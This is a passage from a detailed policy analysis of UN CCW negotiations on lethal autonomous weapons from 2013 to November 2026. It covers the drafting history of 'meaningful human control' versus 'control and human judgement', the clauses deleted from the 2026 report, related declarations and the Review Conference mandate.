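In 2013 the CCW parties asked only for an informal meeting "to discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raised, according to Digital Watch. When delegates met in May 2014, they could use "meaningful human control" freely because nobody had to agree on it. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so a single government could keep the phrase out of them.

The eleven guiding principles the group agreed on in 2019 use other words. One principle requires states to retain "human responsibility" for decisions on using weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Another says that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. Any weapon that a person activates involves some interaction between a person and a machine, so governments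 had little reason to object to this term. Control appears in the principles only as part of a responsible chain of human command and control.

The statements in the group's 2019 and 2023 reports that human judgement is "essential" and that control is "needed" were more useful to later drafters. Neither mentions human control. Together they give almost exactly the phrase of September 2026, in which "control" appears without the adjective "human" that modifies "judgement". Whether or not the Chair had this in mind, no party had objected to either statement when the group adopted it.

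### The rolling text, July 2024 to December 2025

The Chair divided his rolling text into "boxes", each on one element of a possible instrument, as Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, explains. The wording on the human role changed as follows:

| Date | Phrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement | First version |
| November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | "Control" replaced "involvement" |
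| 12 May 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Judgement came first |
| 18 December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The phrase was no longer part of a prohibition |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate" disappeared |
| August 2026 | Control and human judgement | "Human" described only judgement |
| 4 September 2026 | Control and human judgement | The group adopted the August order |

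The first version seems to have borrowed Britain's term, "context-appropriate human involvement", and the American term, "judgement". Both governments disliked "meaningful human control". In return, campaigners received a safeguard, a clause under which nominal human input did not count.

By November 2024 the Chair had replaced "involvement" with "control" and put it before "judgement". This was a substantial gain for campaigners and the governments that agreed with them, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to change anything about it. That draft would have prohibited states from using LAWS that operated without such control and judgement.

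Delegates were still discussing "human control and judgement" in March 2025. The order changed that May, when the Chair circulated a new rolling text and a background paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists the background paper under the title "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Putting judgement first suited the United States, though it still had to accept the word "control". Norway wanted the emphasis on control and, according to the United Nations transcript, later described the phrase "human judgment and control" as "already a major concession".

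The new order also had a justification unrelated to American preferences. In September 2025 Pakistan explained the two nouns to the group, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). Human judgement meant answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Human control meant being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. On these definitions judgement comes first, because a person has to reach a decision before carrying it out.

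The draft of 18 December 2025 kept the phrase on human judgement and control but moved it to the rules for using weapons that states may lawfully have. These rules followed three prohibitions on use, which covered weapons that cannot comply with IHL at all, weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians. In the rules, the CCW GGE on LAWS described human judgement and control as "needed" for compliance with international law. In a later section, the group also asked states to ensure human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle.

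This move conceded more to the military powers than the change of order in May had. Under the November 2024 wording, a state that used a weapon without enough human control would have broken a prohibition. Under the December wording, it would have neglected something the text called necessary and said states "should" ensure. A critic would have had to show that the attack also broke another rule.

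The December draft contained no requirement that weapons be predictable or explainable, although an earlier draft had one. On 28 January 2026 the Chair explained his changes at an online meeting to observers, including states outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Human Rights Watch asked the Chair that month to restore the requirement, and the June draft did so. This probably encouraged delegations to keep asking for old clauses back until the last week.

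### Where "context-appropriate" went

The adjective disappeared between December 2025 and June 2026. Delegations discussed the December draft on 2–6 March, in a session that Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, called the final stretch before the finishing line. On 5 June the Chair circulated a new version without boxes, and on 7 July he included it in the group's draft final report. Hankyoreh 21 gives the June phrase as "human judgement and control", and the ICRC used the same words in August to describe paragraph 36 of the July draft.

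Few delegations had reason to regret the removal of "context-appropriate". Russia had called the term subjective, the United States had objected that its application would vary from state to state, and many campaigners had accepted it only as a substitute for "meaningful". Removing it was an unusual concession because it gave something to both sides, but they had wanted different things in its place. Campaigners wanted a stronger adjective, and the wording now had none, so it no longer gave any indication of how much control or judgement was enough.

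The text still referred to context, but in a separate paragraph on the factors that people should consider. By the final session these included the operational context and the weapon system's overall characteristics and capabilities, which the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction had also listed. Governments then argued about the wording of this paragraph, as they had about the adjective. Canada wanted to keep the statement that the factors "should be considered". Austria, supported by Ireland and Pakistan, wanted "requires" instead of "entails". The United States proposed that people weigh the factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time.

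Israel asked to add "measures implemented prior to use" to the list. This could affect how much control people need to keep, because a state that had tested a weapon thoroughly and limited its search area could cite those measures as a reason to require less of the operator during the attack. In the radar search, for example, a software boundary around 400 square kilometres would be one such measure. It might count in favour of launching without a radio link, although it would do nothing about the storm.

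### The dispute over word order

On 11 August 2026 the Chair circulated what he called "additional suggestions". According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, he told delegates that these did not revise the July draft and were only meant to stimulate discussion. But he organised the first two days of the final session around them. Governments that preferred "human judgement and control" therefore spent those days arguing against the on-screen wording, "control and human judgement", even though the July draft was still formally under consideration.

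The placement of "human" mattered more than the order of the nouns, although people described the dispute as one about order. Readers will normally take "human" to describe both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it describes only "judgement" in "control and human judgement". The Chair could have put control first without this effect by returning to the November 2024 wording, "human control and judgement", but none of the governments that welcomed the inversion asked for that.

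Israel supported the new version because it thought the old one, by presenting human judgment and control as a single concept, "strongly invites" readers to assume that someone has to control the system continuously while it operates. Israel accepted that other readings were possible, but argued that people can exercise much of their judgment before the weapon operates, without supervising the whole operation.

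Britain had a broader reason: it thought the new phrase better described how states control their armed forces and their equipment. Portugal had said that morning that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that may be needed for compliance with IHL, and that the critical thing is to maintain human judgment. It argued that if the text focused on a specific responsibility at one point in a weapon's life, it might overlook the systems of governance that also keep attacks lawful. The United States had made a related point, that automated controls carry out judgments people have already made.

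Pakistan gave the clearest answer to this argument. It asked who sets the boundary of the search area, limits the duration, chooses the target profile and retains the ability to deactivate the weapon, and answered that "there is no other actor who would do these things". If "human" appears before "judgment" but not before "control", the text could suggest that a system applies the control, or even that a machine could control itself. Portugal shared the concern, according to Hankyoreh 21.

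Norway gave three reasons for keeping the focus on human control. The phrase keeps people central to the use of force as machines take over tasks that people used to perform. It makes clear that people still have to interpret the law and apply it to the facts. It also requires them to be able to apply their judgments to the weapon, so that its effects stay in line with what the chain of command intended. Norway acknowledged that some delegations saw the old phrase as the hallmark of a new legal standard, but it would have preferred to agree on what the phrase meant and did not mean.

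Britain is right that much of the control over a weapon is exercised through software, procedures and reviews. But this does not require separating "human" from "control", because the old phrase could cover a boundary that a commander sets and a computer enforces. The change mainly helps a government that wants to count a safeguard as control without showing that anyone chose it for the particular attack. For instance, a timer that the manufacturer installs in every munition controls the munition in some sense, whether or not the commander knows about it.

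The order of the words "judgment" and "control" was less important, and some delegations treated it as separate from the question of who exercises control. The African Group had told the session that human judgment precedes and informs control, and Pakistan cited this as a reason to put judgment first. Japan agreed with the African Group about how the two relate but still supported putting control first.

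Most of the governments that preferred the old phrase would give it up on certain conditions. Greece could accept the new phrase because the text clarified that humans exercise the control. Canada could accept it if the second part of the paragraph remained, and Panama and Colombia could if the group adopted Ireland's proposal. Norway was "not dead set on one specific formulation" and would consider the inversion if the whole package preserved what Norway meant by human control. These conditions shifted much of the argument from the phrase to the sentence that followed it.

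### "Directly or indirectly"

The July draft stated that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In August the Chair reworded this to say that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". A person exercises direct control by steering the weapon, approving its target or aborting its attack. Indirect control means limiting what the weapon can do, for example by setting an area, a time limit or a target profile.

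The August sentence put people back into the part of the paragraph from which the inversion had removed them, which is why Greece and Colombia could accept "control and human judgement". The July wording had said that control need not be constant and direct, but left open whether indirect control alone is enough. The August sentence came much closer to implying that it is, provided that people determine beforehand that the use will be lawful.

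Bangladesh worried that human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria wanted the text to specify that control, whether direct or indirect, must be sufficient for informed human judgment, and that nominal involvement does not count. Nigeria's proposal would have restored the safeguard from the first draft of July 2024 in different words.

Israel had the opposite concern. It liked the words "directly or indirectly" but thought requiring people to make a determination contradicted the idea of indirect control. It proposed allowing either form of control as long as the weapon's use complied with IHL. Under that version, nobody would have to make that determination. Any attack that turned out to be lawful would satisfy the condition, so it would add little to IHL.

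Ireland offered a compromise that accepted the inverted phrase. Its text stated that control and human judgment do not imply constant direct human control, and that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. This addressed Israel's fear of continuous supervision. The text also required people, however they exercise control, to make the necessary judgments and retain the capacity to give effect to them, which prevented a state from treating one decision before launch as sufficient. Norway proposed adding that people could exercise control at different stages of the life cycle, and that their capacity to act would extend to cases "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

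The American alternative was closer to Ireland's than the argument over word order might suggest. According to Pakistan, the United States had proposed that human beings give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. That wording also has people exercising control. Pakistan welcomed it and thought the two sides were closer than they believed. The sides still disagreed about whether people must be able to act on a new judgment or only have to take care, and Singapore's objection that air defence leaves no time to intervene also remained.

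The Chair's revised draft of 3 September reflected those discussions. He told delegates that many found the paragraph acceptable as it stood but that some still had concerns, according to the United Nations transcript. Because delegations regarded the paragraphs on the law, control, context and practical measures as a package, he took all four into an informal session that evening. A week later he told the preparatory meeting that the outcome required control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them.

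### Measures attached to the phrase

Since none of the drafts defined how much control is enough, the list of practical measures was the nearest thing to a threshold. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS had the longest list for which the full wording is useful here, because the later arguments were mostly about taking things off it. States should:

- operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations;
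- ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
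- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The draft used "should", so these measures were not firm duties. It also introduced the list with "inter alia", which meant other measures might do instead or as well. The "and/or" in the fourth item gave states a further choice, since a munition that destroys itself after six hours could satisfy the item even if nobody could stop it before then.

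By July 2026 the list had four items, and the restriction to military objects had been removed. The ICRC called the measures essential and warned that states must not lose "the current level of detail". The August suggestions moved the measures into a separate paragraph and removed the reference to the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for that reference to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible.

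Governments disagreed most about the opening words of the list. Egypt, Pakistan and the ICRC wanted every measure to be compulsory, even if the details varied by weapon. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". South Korea, the United States and Israel saw the list as a set of tools, and Israel wanted to introduce the limits on targets and time with "for example". Canada, which generally supported a human role, also did not think the measures were cumulative obligations.

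The Chair's opening words deliberately left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional, and Norway called them "quite clever" for that reason. Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory but was willing to accept this wording, telling the meeting, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." A government that ignored the whole list would then have trouble explaining how it exercised control, but one that left out a single measure could argue that its circumstances did not call for it.

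In the revised draft of 3 September, the Chair split the first measure into two sub-paragraphs after some delegations told him that the important point was at the beginning. Israel had asked him to keep only the first sentence, on the chain of command, because it found the combination with legal and ethical assessment confusing. The Chair gave the chain of command its own sub-paragraph, and so the prominence Israel wanted, but kept the assessment in the other. He also described part of the list of measures as essentially the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational, which made it harder for governments that had joined the consensus on that report to object.

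Türkiye's statement the following evening about the word "must" suggests that the measures did not become duties. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye named six paragraphs that used the word, including the one on legal reviews. It did not name the paragraph containing the measures, although it commented separately on one of the measures. Türkiye said its list was incomplete, but a government this careful about "must" would probably have mentioned the word if it had applied to the limits on its weapons.

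### The deletions of September 2026

The last session changed other parts of the text as well as the phrase. The text became weaker from the July draft to the revised draft of 3 September, and weaker again in the final report. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists all three documents for the session. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the July text "in either its current form or a stronger one" and to keep paragraph 36, on the human role.

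The Chair himself removed the first major clause, paragraph 34 of the July draft, which dealt with manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. He explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that changing it to "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that a future negotiation could take up the paragraph. The paragraph on control changed from number 36 to number 35.

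Supporters of a treaty accepted the deletion with some reluctance. Austria regretted it, and Brazil thought that further work could resolve the issue. Switzerland called the revised draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that weakening it further could endanger the whole package. South Korea told colleagues that they had already reached their destination. A day and a half remained, and the governments with objections knew by then that most others wanted an agreement badly enough to accept a text they found disappointing.

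Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June draft and found that several more safeguards had gone:

| Clause | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Present | Present | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Present | Present | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
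| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Present | Present | Accounts differ |
| Rule against making or transferring unlawful LAWS | Present | Present | Absent |

The removal of the first clause is the best documented. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text dropped references to all four qualities, and attributes its weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". In the debate of 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day. For example, traceability meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and predictability meant being able to anticipate its behaviour reliably under foreseeable conditions of use.

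Türkiye objected instead that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. According to the ICRC, the July draft required a weapon's functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, which supports Pakistan's point. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, because people who understand how a system reached a result can better find and correct its biases. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, who watched the session, told Hankyoreh 21 that without these words there is less basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

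A weaker requirement took their place. On 3 September the Chair changed the wording from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that it "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. According to his account of the adopted report, the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This preserves part of what Article 36 had asked for. But a weapon that its engineers can understand might meet the requirement even if the commander who launches it does not understand it, which the tracing condition was meant to prevent.

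Opponents of the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects gave incompatible reasons for deleting it. The United States considered it redundant because another paragraph already required states to use LAWS only in accordance with international law. Israel thought it went beyond the law. In its view, IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require that someone be able to foresee a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. Israel would have kept the word "limited" and dropped "anticipated". Austria found the objections hard to understand because the clause had been in the draft for a long time without complaint and, in Austria's view, fully reflected existing obligations.

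If the United States and Austria were right about the law, the deletion did not make any previously unlawful weapon lawful. But it removed the only prohibition that specifically addressed the possibility that no one knows what an autonomous weapon will hit. A state accused of launching an unpredictable munition can now answer that the report contains only the general rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If Israel was right, the ban would have been one of the few parts of the text to change the law.

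The evidence for that deletion, and for the one concerning the number of engagements, comes mainly from Hankyoreh 21's comparison, though the debates make both plausible. The Chair had already removed the limit on engagements in August, and two governments had openly attacked the ban in September. The paragraph numbers are slight further evidence that the ban was deleted. The measure on mission parameters was 37(d) in the draft of 3 September, but Türkiye called it 36(d) the next day, so the Chair had either removed an earlier paragraph or merged two.

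Türkiye's comment also complicates Hankyoreh 21's finding that delegates deleted the requirement of human approval for changes to mission parameters. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye was explaining that paragraph 36(d) did not prevent a weapon from acting within parameters that a human had authorized earlier. Delegates may have removed the clause that night, or they may have kept a clause on mission parameters but dropped the part about human approval, as Israel had proposed. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, so that lawful updates would not need human approval during the operation.

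There was time for late changes because the Chair suspended the meeting on Friday evening, asked delegates to return at 7.30 p.m. and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. This is presumably why the report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch notes that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The drafts also narrowed the body of law that control and judgement are supposed to uphold. The earlier text referred to international law, "in particular IHL". Israel wanted to mention only IHL, while Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted to keep the broader reference because autonomous weapons also raise questions of state responsibility and human rights. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and the Chair adopted similar language from the CCW's preamble. Human Rights Watch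 describes the resulting text as limited to IHL. Norway had read the American proposal more broadly, as including human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

Human Rights Watch adds that the final version cut the references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The cut to design and development fits awkwardly with US policy, since the US directive is addressed mainly to the people who design weapons. It also weakens the British argument for the inversion, which relied on controls throughout a weapon's life cycle, not only during use. The Chair says the report still contains measures for various stages of the life cycle. However, the report gives less attention to the stage at which engineers decide whether a commander will be able to set a boundary or recall a munition.

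Two months later, on 6 November, a research service of the German parliament completed *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), which still lists predictability among the criteria for meaningful or effective human control, along with understanding the system, monitoring it and being able to intervene. Peacemomo had anticipated the direction of the Geneva text when it co-hosted a lunchtime event on 1 September, the day of the main debate on word order, whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

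The following week, Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not want another discussion mandate because it thought this would leave the same issues unresolved. It asked the Review Conference to use the agreed elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol that could restore the deleted clauses.

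## The two phrases in other forums, and the decision of November 2026

Austria wanted a binding protocol from a forum in which any party can block one. Governments have also addressed the human role in other forums, where they could choose which states to work with or outvote their opponents. "Meaningful human control" appears mostly in declarations by states that want a treaty. The documents that the United States led or joined use softer terms and are not legally binding.

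### Regional declarations and General Assembly votes

In February 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica. In their communiqué, they stressed the need to keep "meaningful human control" and called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Caribbean governments repeated the call for a treaty in Port of Spain that September, and West African governments did so in Freetown in April 2024. The phrase still appears alongside calls for a treaty. In September 2026 Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said at an event in New York that there was a need for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control", according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

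Most signatories of a declaration like this give up little, because few of them make autonomous weapons. But they may well face such weapons, so they have a reason to want strict rules.

Sponsors of UN General Assembly resolutions want the largest majority they can get. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on, among other things, "the role of humans in the use of force". This wording names a topic without setting a standard, so supporters of either phrase could vote for the resolution. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

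| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Governments' views, for a report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | A move to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

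The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6, but none of them requires a state to take any action on its weapons.

The 2025 consultations brought in governments that the Geneva talks had missed, as more than sixty UN members are not parties to the CCW. The Chair of the expert group briefed the New York meeting and welcomed the interest of those "new to the process" (den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). But the 2026 resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, urging the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering LAWS (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be a treaty, but the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea still voted against the resolution.

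### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

In February 2023, the United States put forward its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version asked states to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", which brought the language of Directive 3000.09 into an international document. It also asked states to maintain "human control and involvement" in decisions on using nuclear weapons.

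Neither passage appeared in the revised version that the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023. The only remaining references to the human role were "appropriate care" and, in the preamble, "a responsible human chain of command and control". The United States had dropped its own preferred phrase after consulting other governments. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Israel and Türkiye, but not China or Russia. Austria endorsed it while leading the campaign for a treaty, so a government can use the non-binding declaration and still pursue a binding treaty.

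The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for legal reviews, testing, training and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also covers military AI in general, including the software that recommends targets to people, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely leave aside. This broader scope is an advantage over a strict treaty on LAWS for someone whose main worry is a reviewer with 20 seconds per target.

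The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have a similar scope. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, joined a call to action that referred to "appropriate safeguards and human oversight". It also acknowledged that people have limited time and capacity, a more open statement of the limits of supervision than most documents on the subject contain.

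The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed text, the "blueprint for action". It called for states to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". It also restored the nuclear passage that the Americans had dropped from their declaration. About sixty governments endorsed the blueprint, including the United States but not China.

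In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed.

| Document | Human role | Participation | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén communiqué, 2023 | "Meaningful human control" | More than 30 states of one region | No, but calls for a treaty |
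| The Hague call to action, 2023 | "Human oversight" | About 60, with the United States and China | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate care" | 58 by late 2024, without China or Russia | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement" | About 60, with the United States but not China | No |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Human responsibility | 35, without the United States or China | No |
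| Geneva elements, 2026 | "Control and human judgement" | Consensus in the expert group | No |

### What governments proposed for the Review Conference

The last row of the table was the starting point for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and the parties had to decide whether to turn the group's elements into an instrument and, if so, what kind.

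In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal, which was that the experts negotiate a new protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027 and submit a draft the same year. The proposal built on the September elements and contained no prohibitions or restrictions of its own. This made it easier to support, because a government did not first have to choose between the two phrases or say which weapons it wanted to ban.

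On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee handling the question, released a slower version. Løvold reports that it allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and called for a draft protocol by the end. Most supporters of a treaty then united behind this two-year process. Stop Killer Robots had wanted a one-year deadline, and had warned that a mandate without a protocol as its goal would waste resources.

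The American proposal of 4 November instead called for a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents. The experts would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031. The United States argued that states could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

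| Proposal or decision | Result sought | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American points about speed and revision are fair. A protocol can take years to enter into force, and states would have to negotiate again to amend it. But a government can ignore a non-binding text as easily as it can revise it. The United States' timetable also removed much of the advantage in speed, because a first version at the end of 2029 would come later than the draft protocol in either of the rival plans.

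### From "negotiate" a "protocol" to "elaborate" an "instrument"

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and 日本時事新聞 notes that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the preamble to their final declaration. Even so, early in the week a clear majority supported the plan for a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed the shorter deadline, according to Løvold, who followed the talks from Geneva and openly favours a treaty.

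By Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. One proposal would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", a phrase from the 2023 mandate (reproduced in UNODA, 2025), and returned the experts to the kind of work they had just finished. Another would have replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The result's effect on the law was also in dispute. Under one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly clarify or codify existing rules, and develop new ones only "where necessary".

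On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. Løvold describes how supporters of a treaty gave up one feature after another over the following hours. The framework protocol became a protocol again, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

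At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording left the instrument's legal form open but still called for a negotiation and specified some of the content. Russia reportedly objected to both the negotiation and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

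The parties then agreed, in a decision Løvold quotes, that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In a release Ziegler reproduces, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" on regulating the use of LAWS.

"Elaborate" had also been used before. In December 2021 the previous Review Conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UNODA, 2022). Five years later the object of the verb had changed from possible measures to an instrument. In practice, drafting an instrument can be the same as negotiating one, since delegates will argue over each sentence either way. But "negotiate" suggests that governments intend to bind themselves, and Russia's delegates reportedly insisted that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

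### What the experts have to produce by 2028

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the mandate, the instrument is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states to comply, and whether the law needs codification or development. The group therefore has to decide whether to write any new rule, and governments that regard human judgment as only a means of compliance can keep arguing that human judgment needs no new rule.

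The conference also endorsed the September elements, which are the basis for the new text. "Control and human judgement" is now the default wording, and a delegation would need consensus either to restore "meaningful human control" or to remove "control".

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. The Chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group's own report is due at the 2028 meeting. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The group has 20 days in all, whereas the seven states wanted 25 in a single year and Schialer proposed 30.

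Their report must make a recommendation on the instrument's nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The United States or Russia could block that recommendation in 2028. If the recommendation passed, either could later block adoption of the protocol, and a government that blocked neither could still decline to join.

Each side reacted in line with the position it had brought to Geneva. According to Jurist, the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an empty agreement.

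Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is right about the veto but slightly overstates the rest. The American plan would have made the text non-binding from the start and allowed five years for it, whereas the mandate allows two years and leaves a protocol possible. Supporters of a treaty also gained something over the 2023 mandate, since the experts must now write an instrument and not only its elements. But their concession was larger, because they began the week with a majority for a protocol and ended it without an agreed purpose for the text.

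### Whether softer wording brings in more states

Diplomats often argue that vague wording brings in states that would reject anything stronger. The counts from 2026 give this some support. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, a project that monitors states' positions, counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. The First Committee resolution, which called only for negotiations on "an instrument", received 163 votes. The project also notes that some of the 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text had not yet expressly supported a legal instrument.

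These figures measure different things. The 130 is a total of statements gathered over many years, and a state can vote for a resolution without ever having made such a statement. At the conference, the campaign counted 98 states. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them as supporters, while Jurist describes them as supporting such an instrument or open to negotiating one. Still, leaving the legal form open plausibly brought in a few dozen governments.

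The softer wording did not bring in the governments whose participation it was supposed to secure. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. It endorsed the documents of The Hague and Seoul but not that of A Coruña. The summit texts were all non-binding and fairly mild on the human role, so their wording explains little of this shift. The change of administration in January 2025 explains more. China similarly joined the first summit's call but stayed out of the next two texts.

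The night of 20 November is better evidence for the claim, because it shows how Russia responded to each concession. Russia withheld its consent after "protocol" was dropped and the legal form was left open. It consented only when the text no longer contained "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. The softer wording secured participation, but only in two more years of talks, and Russia accepted no limit on any weapon in return.

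Critics conclude that non-binding texts collect signatures without restraining anyone. The Political Declaration is open to this charge. It has no body to check what endorsing states do, and they have published too little to show whether any of them gave up or redesigned a weapon because of it. Its defenders could point to the legal reviews and testing it asks for, which some smaller armed forces may not have had before. Introducing these would be useful, but it would be hard to tell whether the Declaration or the American military's example was the cause.

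The CCW's own protocols fit neither claim very well. Its amended mines protocol of 1996 stopped short of a ban but imposes definite duties, such as making anti-personnel mines detectable, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use outright. States adopted it before any army had used such lasers in war, and it had 111 parties by May 2026. The major powers accepted the strict wording because they had little invested in the weapon. How much a government would lose militarily seems to predict its participation better than the strictness of the text does, and the largest armed forces expect to lose a good deal from rules on autonomous weapons.

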